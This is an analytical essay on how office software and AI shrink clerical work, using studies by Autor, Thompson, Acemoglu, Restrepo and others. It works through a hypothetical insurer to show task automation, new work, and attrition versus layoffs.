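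Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, looked more directly at what happened inside offices. They collected 8 million advertisements for office support jobs from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016, and sorted the software that employers mentioned into 69 kinds. According to the NBER summary, about a million advertisements from 2007 and 2010 listed no technology, and the firms that posted them later added technology requirements. The economists could then follow the same firms before and after they added these requirements.

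Firms asked for more education once they began asking for software skills. The Cleveland Fed reports that each additional kind of software in a job advertisement made the employer 3.9 percentage points more likely to want a college degree and 4.2 points more likely to want experience. Employers also began to list legal, accounting and finance work that managers and professionals had previously done.

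Dillender and Forsythe then compared local labor markets. Where the spread of office software was one standard deviation greater, office support employment was about one percentage point lower, and college graduates in those jobs earned over 3 percent more. Total employment rose, mostly among college-educated women, but wages outside office support fell for workers with and without degrees. So the remaining tasks gained value, but the people who benefited were mostly not those who lost work.

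Software probably doesn't explain all of this. The firms had started asking for more education before they adopted it, and high unemployment in 2010 let employers be choosy. Advertisements also describe the person an employer wants, who may differ from the person it hires. But the Cleveland Fed found that education also rose among people in the job. The share of administrative assistants with a four-year degree rose from 9.5 percent in 1980 to 31.5 percent in 2015 in the New York area, and from 6 to 17.5 percent outside metropolitan areas. Software costs about the same everywhere, but clerks cost more in New York, so firms there had more reason to automate the simple tasks.

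### Expert and inexpert tasks

Losing routine tasks does not always make a job more skilled. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose work was full of routine tasks in 1980. Pay in the table is hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Computers took over | Data entry, basic bookkeeping | Tracking stock, working out prices |
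| People kept | Complex reconciliation, problem-solving | Counting, weighing, stocking shelves |
| Workers, 1980 and 2018 | 1.62 million, 1.11 million | 0.54 million, 1.48 million |
| Pay, 1980 and 2018 | $13.07, $18.17 | $14.30, $12.43 |

In their explanation, the effect of automation depends on whether the machine takes a job's *expert* tasks, which need the most training, or its *inexpert* ones. Accounting clerks lost their inexpert tasks. Every remaining clerk had to be able to handle the difficult ones, so fewer people qualified, and those who did earned more. Inventory clerks lost their expert tasks, which opened the job to almost anyone and pushed pay down. Whether a task is expert depends on the job. Proofreading, for example, is inexpert work for a professor but expert work for an editorial assistant.

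Autor and Thompson matched official descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by how specialized its vocabulary was. When changes in an occupation's tasks raised its average expertise by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 percent. Employment tended to fall as an occupation's average expertise rose, and to grow as the occupation gained tasks.

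Autor and Thompson acknowledge a simpler explanation for the fall in clerical jobs. Their model assumes that demand for each occupation's work is elastic, but a company needs only one set of books however cheap bookkeeping becomes. Software that halves the hours would therefore cut jobs even if qualified clerks were plentiful. The growth in inventory clerks is surely also due in part to the warehouses that online shopping required. Lower demand doesn't explain the wage results as easily, because by itself it should have reduced accounting clerks' pay.

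The model also assumes that some task always remains for a person, but office work already has exceptions. Autor and Thompson classified every 1977 task of typists and bank tellers as routine, so they could not calculate what expertise would be left and had to drop both occupations from that part of the study. Employment of telephone operators and some office machine operators fell far more than the model can account for. A forecaster using the distinction between expert and inexpert tasks should first check that some tasks will remain for people.

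### Typing that moved to the manager's desk

A task can leave an occupation without being automated. Bessen counts a change as automation only if it reduces the labor needed per unit of output. When managers started typing their own letters, secretaries lost that work, but people still typed every letter.

Suppose a manager at the insurer earns $60 an hour. She spends five minutes dictating a letter, and a typist on $20 an hour spends 14.4 minutes producing it on a word processor. If the manager instead types the letter herself in ten minutes, she spends five more minutes on it and the typist spends none. The firm saves 9.4 minutes of labor per letter but loses 20 cents, because the typist's time was worth $4.80 and the manager's extra time is worth $5. It may make the change anyway, because the typist's wages are in the typing budget and the manager's extra time isn't recorded anywhere.

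In *The case of the disappearing secretary*, Manthorpe describes how his mother went on maternity leave in 1982 and came back to find the bosses typing for themselves, "seemingly overnight." The change was slower across the economy, since the number of American secretaries rose until at least the mid-1990s. Office workers now also book their own flights, arrange their own meetings and file their own receipts. Some of these chores are hard to hand back because, as Autor and Thompson note, only the traveler knows why she incurred an expense.

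Forecasters who looked only at what machines could do missed this. Manthorpe quotes a 1986 National Academies report that found "little labor displacement" among secretaries and expected little in the future, because their tasks were varied and involved social relations at work. That was right for about a decade. The number of secretaries and administrative assistants then fell from 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024, according to the Associated Press's *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (2026). Secretaries' tasks were varied, but it turned out that managers could do many of them themselves once they had email and a shared calendar.

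AI makes it easier to transfer tasks from one worker to another. A manager who would never have learned the accounting software can ask an AI agent to run the report, then check the result herself. The clerk's job can then disappear well before AI is reliable enough to do the whole task alone.

### When one task limits output

Suppose the insurer also employs ten claims clerks, who together settle 1,000 claims a week. Each claim takes 24 minutes, divided equally among ten tasks. In Bessen's model, a worker's time per unit is the sum of the times for each task, so a fully automated task drops out of the sum.

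| Tasks automated | Clerk's minutes per claim | Clerks needed for 1,000 claims a week | Claims a week needed to keep ten clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 of 10 | 12 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.4 | 1 | 10,000 |
| All | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

When a computer does nine of the ten tasks needed to settle a claim, the tenth limits output. A clerk can settle at most ten times as many claims as before, however fast the computer is. Economists call such tasks complements, because a claim is finished only when all of them are done.

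According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the time AI saves depends on the order of the tasks as well as their number. Suppose AI does five of the ten tasks and the clerk needs a minute to check the work each time it comes back to her. She saves 11 minutes per claim if the five tasks come in a row, because she checks only once, but seven if they alternate with hers, because she checks five times.

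In May 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the hopeful reading of such cases, saying that when AI does 90 percent of a job "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks when that would happen. It could happen if demand grew tenfold, which is unlikely for claims because they follow accidents, or if workers used the time they gained to do the last task better. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, call this second possibility the focus mechanism and show that total pay can rise under partial automation because the machine's output makes the remaining human task more valuable.

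Suppose the tenth task is judging whether a claim is genuine. A clerk who spends 2.4 minutes on each claim gets 10 percent wrong, and one who spends the full 24 minutes gets 4 percent wrong. Keeping all ten clerks prevents 60 mistakes a week. The nine extra clerks cost $7,200 a week, so they are worth keeping only if the average mistake costs the insurer more than $120. A mistake on a warehouse fire probably costs more than that, but one on a cracked windshield probably doesn't, so the insurer might keep a few clerks for large claims and lay off the rest.

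Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of AI exposure, which add up tasks one at a time, overstate job losses when tasks are complements. This conclusion holds only while at least one of the complementary tasks needs a person.

### Letting the last task go

If AI learns to judge claims as accurately as the careful clerks, for ten cents per claim, all ten clerks become unnecessary at once, including those whom the first nine steps had made more valuable. Growth in claims doesn't save their jobs, because claims no longer need any clerk time. Pay may stop rising before that point. Gans notes that once full automation is a credible threat, the firm has a better alternative to its clerks, even though each clerk's contribution is still growing.

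*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) turns this into a formula for the whole economy. It assumes that a job disappears only when machines can do all of its core tasks, and that tasks become automatable independently of one another. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, a job with τ core tasks disappears with probability β^τ. If every job has ten core tasks, about 0.1 percent of jobs disappear when machines can do half of all tasks, 35 percent when they can do 90 percent of tasks, and 90 percent when they can do 99 percent.

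On those assumptions, employment statistics would look reassuring until late in the process and then change very quickly. But independence is a poor assumption for clerical work, because a clerk's tasks are mostly reading, checking, writing and replying, and a system that has learned nine of a clerk's ten tasks has probably nearly learned the tenth. If all of a job's tasks became automatable together, 90 percent of jobs would be gone when machines could do 90 percent of tasks. The share of clerical jobs lost should fall between that figure and the one for independent tasks, and clerical jobs are likely to go earlier than jobs that mix paperwork with other work, such as nursing.

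### Computers that do not need rules

Earlier software could not do nonroutine tasks because a programmer had to state the rules. Language models learn from examples, so nobody has to state them. Autor and Thompson think AI has arguably overcome the obstacle Polanyi identified, that people know more than they can explain. They think it has also reversed the obstacle, since these systems now hold knowledge that they mostly cannot explain to people. In 1990, tasks such as working out what a confused caller wants or softening a refusal letter were safe from automation because nobody could write rules for them, but that reason no longer applies.

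The Cleveland Fed cites a 2023 estimate that 24 percent of clerical tasks were highly exposed to AI and another 58 percent were moderately exposed. The estimate predates agents that can operate office software, so it is probably low by now. The Cleveland Fed also cites a study of 321 French firms that adopted AI in 2019 and 2020. Their total employment grew, but their clerical work shrank, even with the weaker AI of the time.

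AI may also change which part of a job stays with people. Office software usually took over the clerical tasks that required little expertise, but AI can take over the tasks that require judgment and leave the simpler ones, as computers did for inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson point to customer service, where AI tools substantially improved junior agents' work by helping them master the job sooner. They suspect this stage is temporary. In chess, teams of a person and a computer briefly beat both people and computers playing alone, until human help no longer improved the computers' play.

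Advertised pay already seems to follow the expert and inexpert pattern. Manthorpe describes a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. Salaries rose in occupations where automation raised the level of expertise required, but not in those where it lowered it. He reports that they expect pay to rise for human resources specialists and fall for executive secretaries.

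The administrative assistants the Associated Press interviewed in 2026 are more optimistic. Deanna Danger, an executive assistant at Vanderbilt University, has AI take notes in meetings, so she now takes part in them. Work that used to take her hours takes under five minutes. This is an example of the focus mechanism, and it may well make her more valuable. But the people in the article are mostly enthusiasts, and one sells AI training to assistants. The number of assistants fell by 40 percent in the two decades to 2024. Most of that decline came before these tools existed, and it happened while the remaining assistants were taking on more responsible work.

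### What might keep a task with a person

A firm may still have reasons to give a task to a person when the task no longer requires human abilities. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, treat those reasons as costs. In their model, a firm adds the expected cost of unreliability, broken rules and lost reputation to the price of the AI, adds the cost of human errors and absences to the wage, and gives the task to whichever is cheaper.

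In the claims example, a clerk's check costs 80 cents, and a 10 percent chance of a $120 mistake adds $12, for a total of $12.80. AI that costs ten cents and is wrong 12 percent of the time comes to $14.50, so the clerk keeps the task even though her check costs eight times as much. If the AI's error rate falls to 10 percent, its total is $12.10 and the clerk loses the whole task. The model isn't based on data, but it shows why the protection a job gets from accountability for mistakes can go from complete to almost none within a year.

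Tasks that require someone to be physically present, such as opening the post, greeting visitors and counting stock, will stay with people until robots can do them, which may take longer than automating computer work. But few office jobs consist mainly of such tasks. For example, one of the assistants in the Associated Press article works from El Salvador for an American company, and her employer says AI could not replace her.

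An executive assistant's employer values her for her judgment and her understanding of the people the company deals with. That trust is probably her best protection, but it does less for a payroll clerk whom nobody outside the office has met. Customers' trust can also change with experience, as it did with cash machines.

Legally required sign-off could last longest, because better models don't change the legal requirement. How many jobs it saves depends on the wording of the law. If a person must spend 2.4 minutes reviewing each decision, an insurer needs one full-time reviewer for every 1,000 claims a week. If a named officer must answer for the system as a whole, one person is enough for any number of claims. Such rules also tend to protect the person who signs. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that protecting a set of tasks can preserve the top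 job while eliminating the less expert role below it. A rule requiring a licensed adjuster's signature would save the adjuster's job, but the insurer could still cut the clerk who prepared the file.

Economic theory gives some reason to expect that people will keep a small share of tasks for a long time. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model machines that improve as data accumulates. On their assumptions, the economy approaches full automation even when tasks are complements, but the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law. In the simplest case, if people still do 10 percent of tasks after ten years, they do 5 percent after twenty and 1 percent after a hundred. The model assumes diminishing returns to data, and a system that could learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples might not follow that path.

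Even if a long tail of tasks stays with people, few clerical jobs may remain, because firms can combine the leftover tasks into fewer jobs. If ten clerks each keep a tenth of their old work, the insurer can employ one clerk to do what remains. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040. A clerical forecast that runs past the early 2030s needs two versions, one in which the last few tasks stay with people and one in which they don't.

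## Estimating how much new work appears

Clerks who lose tasks may also find work in tasks that nobody did before. A forecaster in 1950 probably would not have listed keypunch operator or computer operator among the next jobs for the insurer's typists, yet by 1980 those two occupations employed more than three-quarters of a million people. Extra demand creates more of the same tasks, and automation can make a job's remaining tasks more valuable, but new work adds tasks that did not exist when the forecast was made.

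### Tasks lost and tasks added

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks, each of which goes either to people or to machines. When a machine takes over a task, labor loses part of the list, which they call the displacement effect. Cheaper production lets firms sell more, which raises demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have the advantage lengthen labor's part of the list again, which they call the *reinstatement effect*. The accounting rests on one identity:

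*Wage bill = value of output × labor's share of it*

Suppose the insurer's work consists of 100 tasks and it spends the same amount on each. Labor's share of output then equals the share of tasks that people do.

| Step | Tasks done by people | All tasks | Labor's share | Output | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 100 | 60% | $10.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Machines take over 10 tasks | 50 | 100 | 50% | $10.0 million | $5.0 million |
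| Cheaper policies raise sales by 8% | 50 | 100 | 50% | $10.8 million | $5.4 million |
| The insurer adds 10 new tasks for people | 60 | 110 | 54.5% | $10.8 million | $5.9 million |

If pay stays the same, the number of jobs changes in proportion to the wage bill. Ten new tasks don't quite make up for the ten lost ones, and the insurer would need 12 or 13 to keep the same number of jobs. With no new tasks, sales would have to rise by 20 percent. Some machines hardly raise sales. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* gives the example of self-checkout, where customers do the scanning, the store employs fewer cashiers, and groceries get no cheaper. In such cases new tasks would have to make up for nearly all the lost work.

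*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) points out that without new tasks, the model predicts that labor's share of national income will mostly fall and that workers will crowd into fewer and fewer kinds of work. Instead, labor's share has risen and fallen over the decades, and the variety of jobs has grown. But in the United States, labor's share has dropped by about six percentage points since the early 2000s.

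Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the balance of automation and new tasks from industry data, mainly changes in labor's share of each industry's income, rather than by counting tasks. They attribute the slower employment growth of the last three decades to a weaker boost to labor demand from new tasks, slower productivity growth and faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing. Their method works best for the balance between automation and new tasks, because an industry that automates ten tasks and adds ten looks much the same as one that does neither.

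### How a job title becomes new

A more direct method is to count new job titles. People describe their jobs on the American census form in their own words, and Census Bureau coders sort the answers with an index of about 35,000 occupation titles. When several answers fit no title in the index, the coders alert their managers, who add a title if the job is distinct and common enough. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and counted the new titles. They removed rewordings by hand, such as "Software applications developer," because the index already had "Software developer."

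A title's date is therefore when the job became common enough for the Bureau to list it. Orville and Wilbur Wright each reported selling bicycles in the 1900 census and inventing aeroplanes in the 1910 census, but "Airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered in 2000, though people had done that work for decades.

The Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title, so researchers estimate it. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they assume 5 percent of its workers do new work. Using this method, Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. The figure was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers.

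The estimate is rough because it assumes that new titles fill with workers at once, in proportion to the number of titles. The original answers survive for 1940, and they show that the number of people in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one. Lin, the economist who devised the method, checked it in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2009) against a 1971 survey that recorded detailed titles, and found that most of the titles the government would list as new in 1977 had few workers or none.

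The method can also undercount new work when an occupation keeps its title while its tasks change, as secretaries' did. It can't show which jobs died out, because the Bureau rarely removes old titles in case someone reports them again. The 60 percent is also a gross figure, so it doesn't mean that 60 percent of today's jobs would be missing without new kinds of work. If nobody had invented solar panels, a solar electrician might have been an ordinary electrician.

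If new titles had replaced old ones at a steady rate, 60 percent over 78 years would mean about 11 percent of jobs turned over each decade. Estimates for shorter periods vary a lot. Both series in the table come from Esposito and Zhang, who quote Lin's figures for one and calculate the other from Autor and colleagues' data.

| Year of measurement | Lin: share of workers in new work | Esposito and Zhang: share of labor in new titles |
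|---|---|---|
| 1940 | none | 9.7% (titles from the 1930s) |
| 1950 | none | 26.7% (titles from the 1940s, index reorganized) |
| 1980 | 8.5% (titles from 1965–77) | none |
| 1990 | 8.2% (titles from 1977–91) | 3.8% (titles from the 1980s) |
| 2000 | 4.4% (titles from the 1990s) | 11.4% (titles from the 1990s) |
| 2018 | none | 9.9% (titles from 2000–18) |

The two series differ for the decades when personal computers spread. Between 1990 and 2000, new work nearly halved in Lin's figures but tripled in the other series. Part of Lin's decline comes from his switch from the Labor Department's dictionary of occupations, which he used for the first two figures, to the census index for the third. His periods also differ in length, covering 12, 14 and 10 years. Adjusted to ten years each, his figures are about 7.1, 5.9 and 4.4 percent. A forecaster can't tell from these numbers whether computers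 sped up new work or slowed it, and would do better to use a range, perhaps 4 to 11 percent of jobs per decade.

### Where new work appeared

Between 1940 and 1980, according to Autor and colleagues, new job titles were spread across occupations, including office work, in roughly the same proportions as existing jobs. After 1980 the flow of new work into clerical, production, construction and transport occupations fell sharply. New professional jobs offset the whole decline for college graduates, and a sharp rise in new low-paid jobs in personal and health services offset most of it for workers without degrees.

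Autor and colleagues also examined which inventions lead to new work. They compared the text of American patents issued from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of each occupation's tasks and, separately, with its job titles, which indicate what the occupation produces. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing resembles the tasks of mail handlers, so they counted it as *automation* for that occupation. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails resembles the title of fingernail technician, so they counted it as *augmentation*, meaning it adds to what the occupation can offer.

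New titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents did not predict new titles, and employment fell in occupations exposed to automation. To test whether the inventions caused these changes, Autor and colleagues used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict patents, and found the same pattern. New titles also appeared more slowly in occupations where competition from Chinese imports reduced demand.

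These results make it risky to assume that automation itself creates new work. AI that settles claims may produce no new tasks for claims clerks, and if it also reduces demand for their work, fewer new tasks are likely to appear in that occupation. The researchers consider their patent measures too rough to estimate how many jobs an invention adds or removes.

### Computer jobs against clerical jobs

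Computers created clerical jobs before they eliminated many. The changes in the table are large enough to compare, even though they come from different surveys and years.

| Occupation | Period | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Stenographers | 1950–80 | −337,000 |
| Typists | 1970–80 | about −240,000 |
| Keypunch operators | 1950–80 | +307,000 |
| Computer operators | 1950–80 | about +400,000 |
| Typists | 1984–2000 | −440,000 |
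| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1980–2018 | −510,000 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 2004–24 | −1.4 million |
| Information-security analysts | since 1998 | about +200,000 |
| Social-media managers | since 1998 | about +65,000 |

Up to 1980, the two computer occupations gained more jobs than typists and stenographers lost. Hunt and Hunt found that the number of computer operators had grown by more than 22 percent a year since 1950. But there were fewer operators in 2000 than in 1988, and later computing jobs were mostly of another kind. The two newest occupations in the table, taken from labor analyst Sigelman's *How the Internet Rewired Work* (2025), together have less than a fifth as many jobs as secretaries lost. Counting programmers and software developers would add many more, but few typists could move into those jobs.

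Esposito and Zhang estimate that job titles added since 1990 accounted for 32.4 million full-time jobs in 2018, a fifth of all full-time jobs in the economy. Occupations that shrank between 1990 and 2018 lost 11.1 million jobs, so new titles added 2.9 jobs for each one lost. But an occupation can also lose ground by growing more slowly than total employment. If losses are measured against the jobs each occupation would have had by growing as fast as total employment, they come to 29.6 million, and the ratio drops to 1.09.

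Even the lower ratio probably overstates new work relative to losses, because the count of new jobs includes new titles inside shrinking occupations, while the count of losses leaves out old jobs that disappeared inside growing ones. Esposito and Zhang present the ratio as an accounting comparison, and neither version of it isolates the jobs that machines eliminated.

Different people probably held the old jobs and the new ones. Lin found that workers in new occupations had more education than other workers, that this gap had widened since 1980, and that new work was concentrated in cities with many graduates and a wide variety of industries. In 2026, Autor and colleagues used the original job descriptions from recent census surveys and found that new work goes disproportionately to younger and more educated people, even within the same occupation and industry. New work also pays more, but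 the extra pay fades as more people learn the skills it requires.

Location also kept some people out of the new work. *Technology Shocks and Urban Development* describes how computers replaced bookkeepers and telephone operators while creating work in programming and software, and argues that the new work went to cities whose workers already had suitable skills. A typist in a city without such work would have had to move as well as retrain to get it. Finding out whether typists did either would require data that follow individuals.

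### Old firms and new firms

New tasks may also arrive through new firms. In Esposito and Zhang's Census data, firms that started in 1978 or later had 45.7 million workers in 1998, or 42 percent of payroll jobs. Between 1978 and 1998, employment at older firms fell by 5.7 million. Each year's new firms still had about 80 percent of their initial jobs five years later.

That is a large share, but it is weak evidence about computers. A firm in its first year can only add jobs, because it had none before, so new firms will lead job creation in almost any period. Esposito and Zhang don't compare these decades with earlier ones, and they accept that the accounting alone can't identify an effect of technology. New firms also hire people for familiar work, as a new insurer did in 1985 when it needed typists.

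Their comparison of industries comes closer to a test. They measured how exposed each of 84 industries was to automation patents, then compared job growth at firms that existed before 1977 with growth at firms that arrived later. The table gives the difference associated with one standard deviation more exposure, in percentage points of the industry's 1978 employment. Standard errors are in parentheses, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

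| Year | Older firms | Firms that entered from 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −4.95 (1.84) | +0.82 (1.28) |
| 1983 | −5.30 (2.23) | +1.10 (1.36) |
| 1990 | −6.82 (4.87) | +5.36 (3.84) |
| 1998 | −9.39 (6.57) | +5.94 (7.17) |

Only the early losses at older firms are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and only in 1982 and 1983. A deep recession and its aftermath also fell in those years and may have hit exposed industries harder for reasons other than computerization. The later gains at newer firms are consistent with new work making up for lost work, but they are not statistically distinguishable from zero in any year.

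The comparison is even less informative about offices. When Esposito and Zhang replaced the patent measure with the amount of routine mental work in an industry, which describes clerical jobs better, the differences were small and imprecise for both groups of firms. So the order in which jobs disappeared and appeared is reasonably clear for industries exposed to automation in general, but unknown for those that employed the most clerks.

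Their finding of no link between AI exposure and jobs up to early 2026 rests on 72 industries and leaves room for a modest effect. One standard deviation more exposure to language models was associated with 0.85 percent fewer jobs since late 2022, with a standard error of 0.98. That estimate is compatible with anything from a 2.8 percent loss to a 1 percent gain.

Signs of new activity are clearer in firm formation. Esposito and Zhang cite one study in which it rose by more than 10 percent in industries where AI helps with the tasks of starting a business, and another in which exposed industries had about 20 percent more startups, though the startups were smaller than usual. They also cite figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, in which AI-related roles grew by 19 percent from a small base between November 2022 and August 2026, while other roles grew by 3 percent.

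### Why losses show up before gains

New work takes longer than job losses to appear in the statistics. A firm that dismisses a typist removes her from its payroll the same month, but someone developing a new service may spend a year or two working unpaid or as a contractor before hiring anyone. Even then, the new job has no title of its own, so statisticians put it under a familiar name or in a leftover category until the next revision of the index.

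Suppose AI eliminates 1,000 clerical jobs a year and creates 1,000 new jobs, but the new jobs take two years to appear in the records. Total employment doesn't change, but the records show a loss of 1,000 jobs after one year and 2,000 after two. The apparent loss then stays at 2,000 for as long as the process continues. The error equals the number of jobs lost each year times the delay in years, so it doubles if AI eliminates jobs twice as fast, even if AI still creates as many jobs as it eliminates.

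Esposito and Zhang used their model for a similar calculation, in the case where AI's gain spreads over seven years and paid hours dip only slightly. If new activity takes an average of one to three years to reach payrolls, a 0.23 percent dip is recorded as a dip of 0.6 to 1.0 percent. Hours actually recover after about seven years, but the recovery appears in the records after about eight to twelve.

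Some of the missing work may already exist outside payrolls. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. Esposito and Zhang use these businesses' average receipts to estimate that the increase was equivalent to 1.3 million payroll jobs, but most of the businesses are part-time and nobody knows how many of them AI helped create.

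Forecasts have a similar bias because their tables list only existing occupations. A forecaster can look up how many typists there are and estimate how many fewer will be needed with word processors, but can't look up an occupation that has no name. Hunt and Hunt made this objection to Leontief and Duchin, arguing that electronic office equipment could lead to new goods and services. Sigelman recalls that in 1998 few people could have imagined a social-media manager. The internet's largest job gains were in warehouse and delivery occupations, which forecasters could have named but did not connect with the internet.

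Payroll totals include a new job from the first paycheck, whatever statisticians call it. A lasting fall in total employment would therefore be evidence that new work is not keeping pace, but a shortage of new job titles would not, because new titles are recorded late. New jobs can also appear before old ones are lost. Offices hired hundreds of thousands of keypunch and computer operators while total clerical employment was still rising, because the early machines could do little without people to feed and run them.

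### Who gets the new tasks

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks raise demand for labor only because people have the advantage over machines in doing them. Once the insurer's AI settles claims, managers might want someone to check a sample of decisions for unfair treatment of particular neighborhoods, which nobody did before. A clerk on $20 an hour would take 30 minutes per file, which costs $10. An AI auditor would cost 50 cents per file and need three minutes of a person's time to confirm the result, for a total of $1.50. The insurer would use the AI auditor, so the new task would create three minutes of human work per file instead of 30.

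The number of people in new work depends on how many new tasks appear each year and how long people keep them. If enough new tasks appear each year to employ 1 percent of workers, new work eventually employs 30 percent of workers if people keep the tasks for 30 years, but only 3 percent if they keep them for three. Computer operating was a growing occupation for more than 30 years. General AI could do many new tasks as they appear, so people might keep them for only months, even if as many new tasks appear as before.

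Autor and colleagues discuss an extreme version from the economist Daniel Susskind, in which machines take over more and more tasks until labor's share of income approaches zero. They quote Leontief's 1983 remark that people would lose their importance in production as horses did when tractors arrived. Economists have usually answered such fears by pointing out that the amount of work is not fixed, and since 1891 they have called the opposite belief the lump of labor fallacy. Autor and colleagues think this answer is weaker than it looks, because firms need not hire people to do the extra work.

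One kind of new work is already temporary by design. AI laboratories pay people to grade and annotate material used to train their systems. One supplier was reportedly paying about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total, and Esposito and Zhang estimate that the whole industry amounts to tens of thousands of full-time jobs. The better the contractors do this work, the less of the same training the systems will need, though developers may keep moving on to harder material.

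New tasks require knowledge that few people have yet, which is how Autor and colleagues explain the extra pay for new work. The argument that new work will last is that machines may lack this knowledge too, since they learn from records of past work and a new task has few. The lack of records protected wind turbine technicians, who had to learn by handling turbines. It is likely to protect office work for less time, because an office task produces written records from the first day, and once one copy of an AI system has learned the task, every copy can do it.

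A better argument is that much new work did not come from technology. The titles added to the index since 1940 include tattooer, hypnotherapist, sommelier and drama therapist, which reflect changing tastes and rising incomes. Customers for these services are partly paying for the person, and a richer society may want many more such services. But this has little effect on the clerical staffing ratio. Conference planner is the closest to office work of the researchers' examples of such jobs, and AI agents can already do much of the arranging.

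Governments can also create new work. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarizes evidence that building war plants in the 1940s helped local workers into better-paid and more skilled jobs. Those plants needed people to run their machines, so a public program to build largely automated factories would create fewer jobs. Paying for more teachers or home care would create many jobs, though not necessarily new kinds of work.

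People may also keep some tasks that AI does better. If computing is scarce, firms will use it where it is worth most and pay people to do the other tasks, at wages that depend on what it would cost to use AI instead. Sigelman adds that most jobs combine judgment, coordination and responsibility, and expects AI to shift people toward supervision and exceptions. That describes current systems well, but applying it to general AI means assuming that machines won't be able to supervise or handle exceptions, which is disputed.

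A forecaster who adds new work to an AI forecast should not simply carry forward the historical rate of 4 to 11 percent of jobs per decade, because that range measures how fast new job titles appeared when only people could fill most of them. The forecaster also needs to know how long people now do a new task before AI can do it alone. Employers could measure this by recording when a task first appears in a job advertisement and when an AI system first does it without help. If that interval is still years for tasks that began in 2025 and 2026, including auditing AI, the old rate is a reasonable starting point. If it has fallen to months, most of the new work will never become paid jobs for people.

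## Judging whether jobs shrink through less hiring or through layoffs

Suppose a forecaster concludes that the insurer will eventually need six typists instead of ten. If the need falls over ten years, the insurer can cut all four jobs by not replacing typists who leave. But if it falls within a few months, four people will be laid off at once and have to look for work alongside everyone nearby offices have just laid off.

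### How fast an occupation can shrink without layoffs

The number of American secretaries and administrative assistants fell 40 percent over twenty years, to 2.1 million in 2024. At a steady pace, that is 2.5 percent a year. The same fall over five years would be 9.7 percent a year.

Whether employers can manage such a fall without layoffs depends on how many workers leave anyway. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational openings and separations* counts workers as leaving an occupation if they stop working altogether, for example by retiring, or transfer to a different occupation. A secretary who moves to a secretarial job at another firm doesn't count. The Bureau's *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* projects 358,300 openings a year from 2024 to 2034, on about 3.45 million jobs, with almost no change in the total. Nearly all the openings must therefore replace leavers, which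 implies that about 10.4 percent of secretaries leave the occupation each year.

The 3.45 million jobs and the 2.1 million workers come from different counts, so a forecaster shouldn't mix them. She can apply the leaving rate to either.

| Time for the number of secretaries to fall 40% | Yearly fall | What employers do if 10.4% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2.5% | Replace 76 of every 100 leavers |
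| 10 years | 5.0% | Replace 52 of every 100 |
| 5 years | 9.7% | Replace 7 of every 100 |
| 3 years | 15.7% | Replace nobody and lay off about 5% of staff a year |
| 2 years | 22.5% | Replace nobody and lay off about 12% of staff a year |

If every employer stopped hiring secretaries, attrition alone would produce the 40 percent fall in about four years and eight months, so a faster fall would require layoffs.

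The result depends heavily on how the Bureau counts leavers. Wolf and Lockard (2018) explain in *Occupational separations* that the Bureau used to compare the size of each age group in an occupation at two dates, so a leaver and a newcomer of the same age canceled out. For 2014 to 2024, that method gave an average replacement rate of 23.5 percent across all occupations, or about 2.4 percent a year. A forecaster using that rate would have concluded that the actual decline in secretaries had used up all the available attrition. Wolf and Lockard consider the old rates unrealistically low because they imply that the average worker would stay in the same occupation for another 21 years.

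The newer rate is probably too high for this purpose because it includes people who lost their jobs and then changed occupation or stopped looking for work. Eck (1984), in *New occupational separation data improve estimates of job replacement needs*, lists job loss among the reasons for leaving, along with better pay, family and school. The most an occupation could shrink without layoffs is therefore somewhat below 10.4 percent.

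The limit also falls when other jobs are scarce, because fewer secretaries can transfer. If half of those who leave are transferring to other jobs, and AI brings office hiring to a halt, only 5.2 percent of secretaries would leave each year. Cutting their jobs by 40 percent through attrition alone would then take nearly ten years. Employers who wanted to make the same cut in five years would also have to lay off about 4.5 percent of their secretaries each year. General AI could therefore speed up the decline in jobs while slowing attrition.

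Employers must also be willing to wait for staff to leave. A typist on $20 an hour costs the insurer $41,600 a year. If the word processors all arrive at once and one typist leaves at the end of each year, the insurer pays four surplus typists in the first year, three in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth, a total of $416,000. Dismissing all four at the start with six months' pay each would cost $83,200. But if the insurer introduces the machines gradually, freeing up one typist's work each time a typist leaves, it has no surplus staff to pay.

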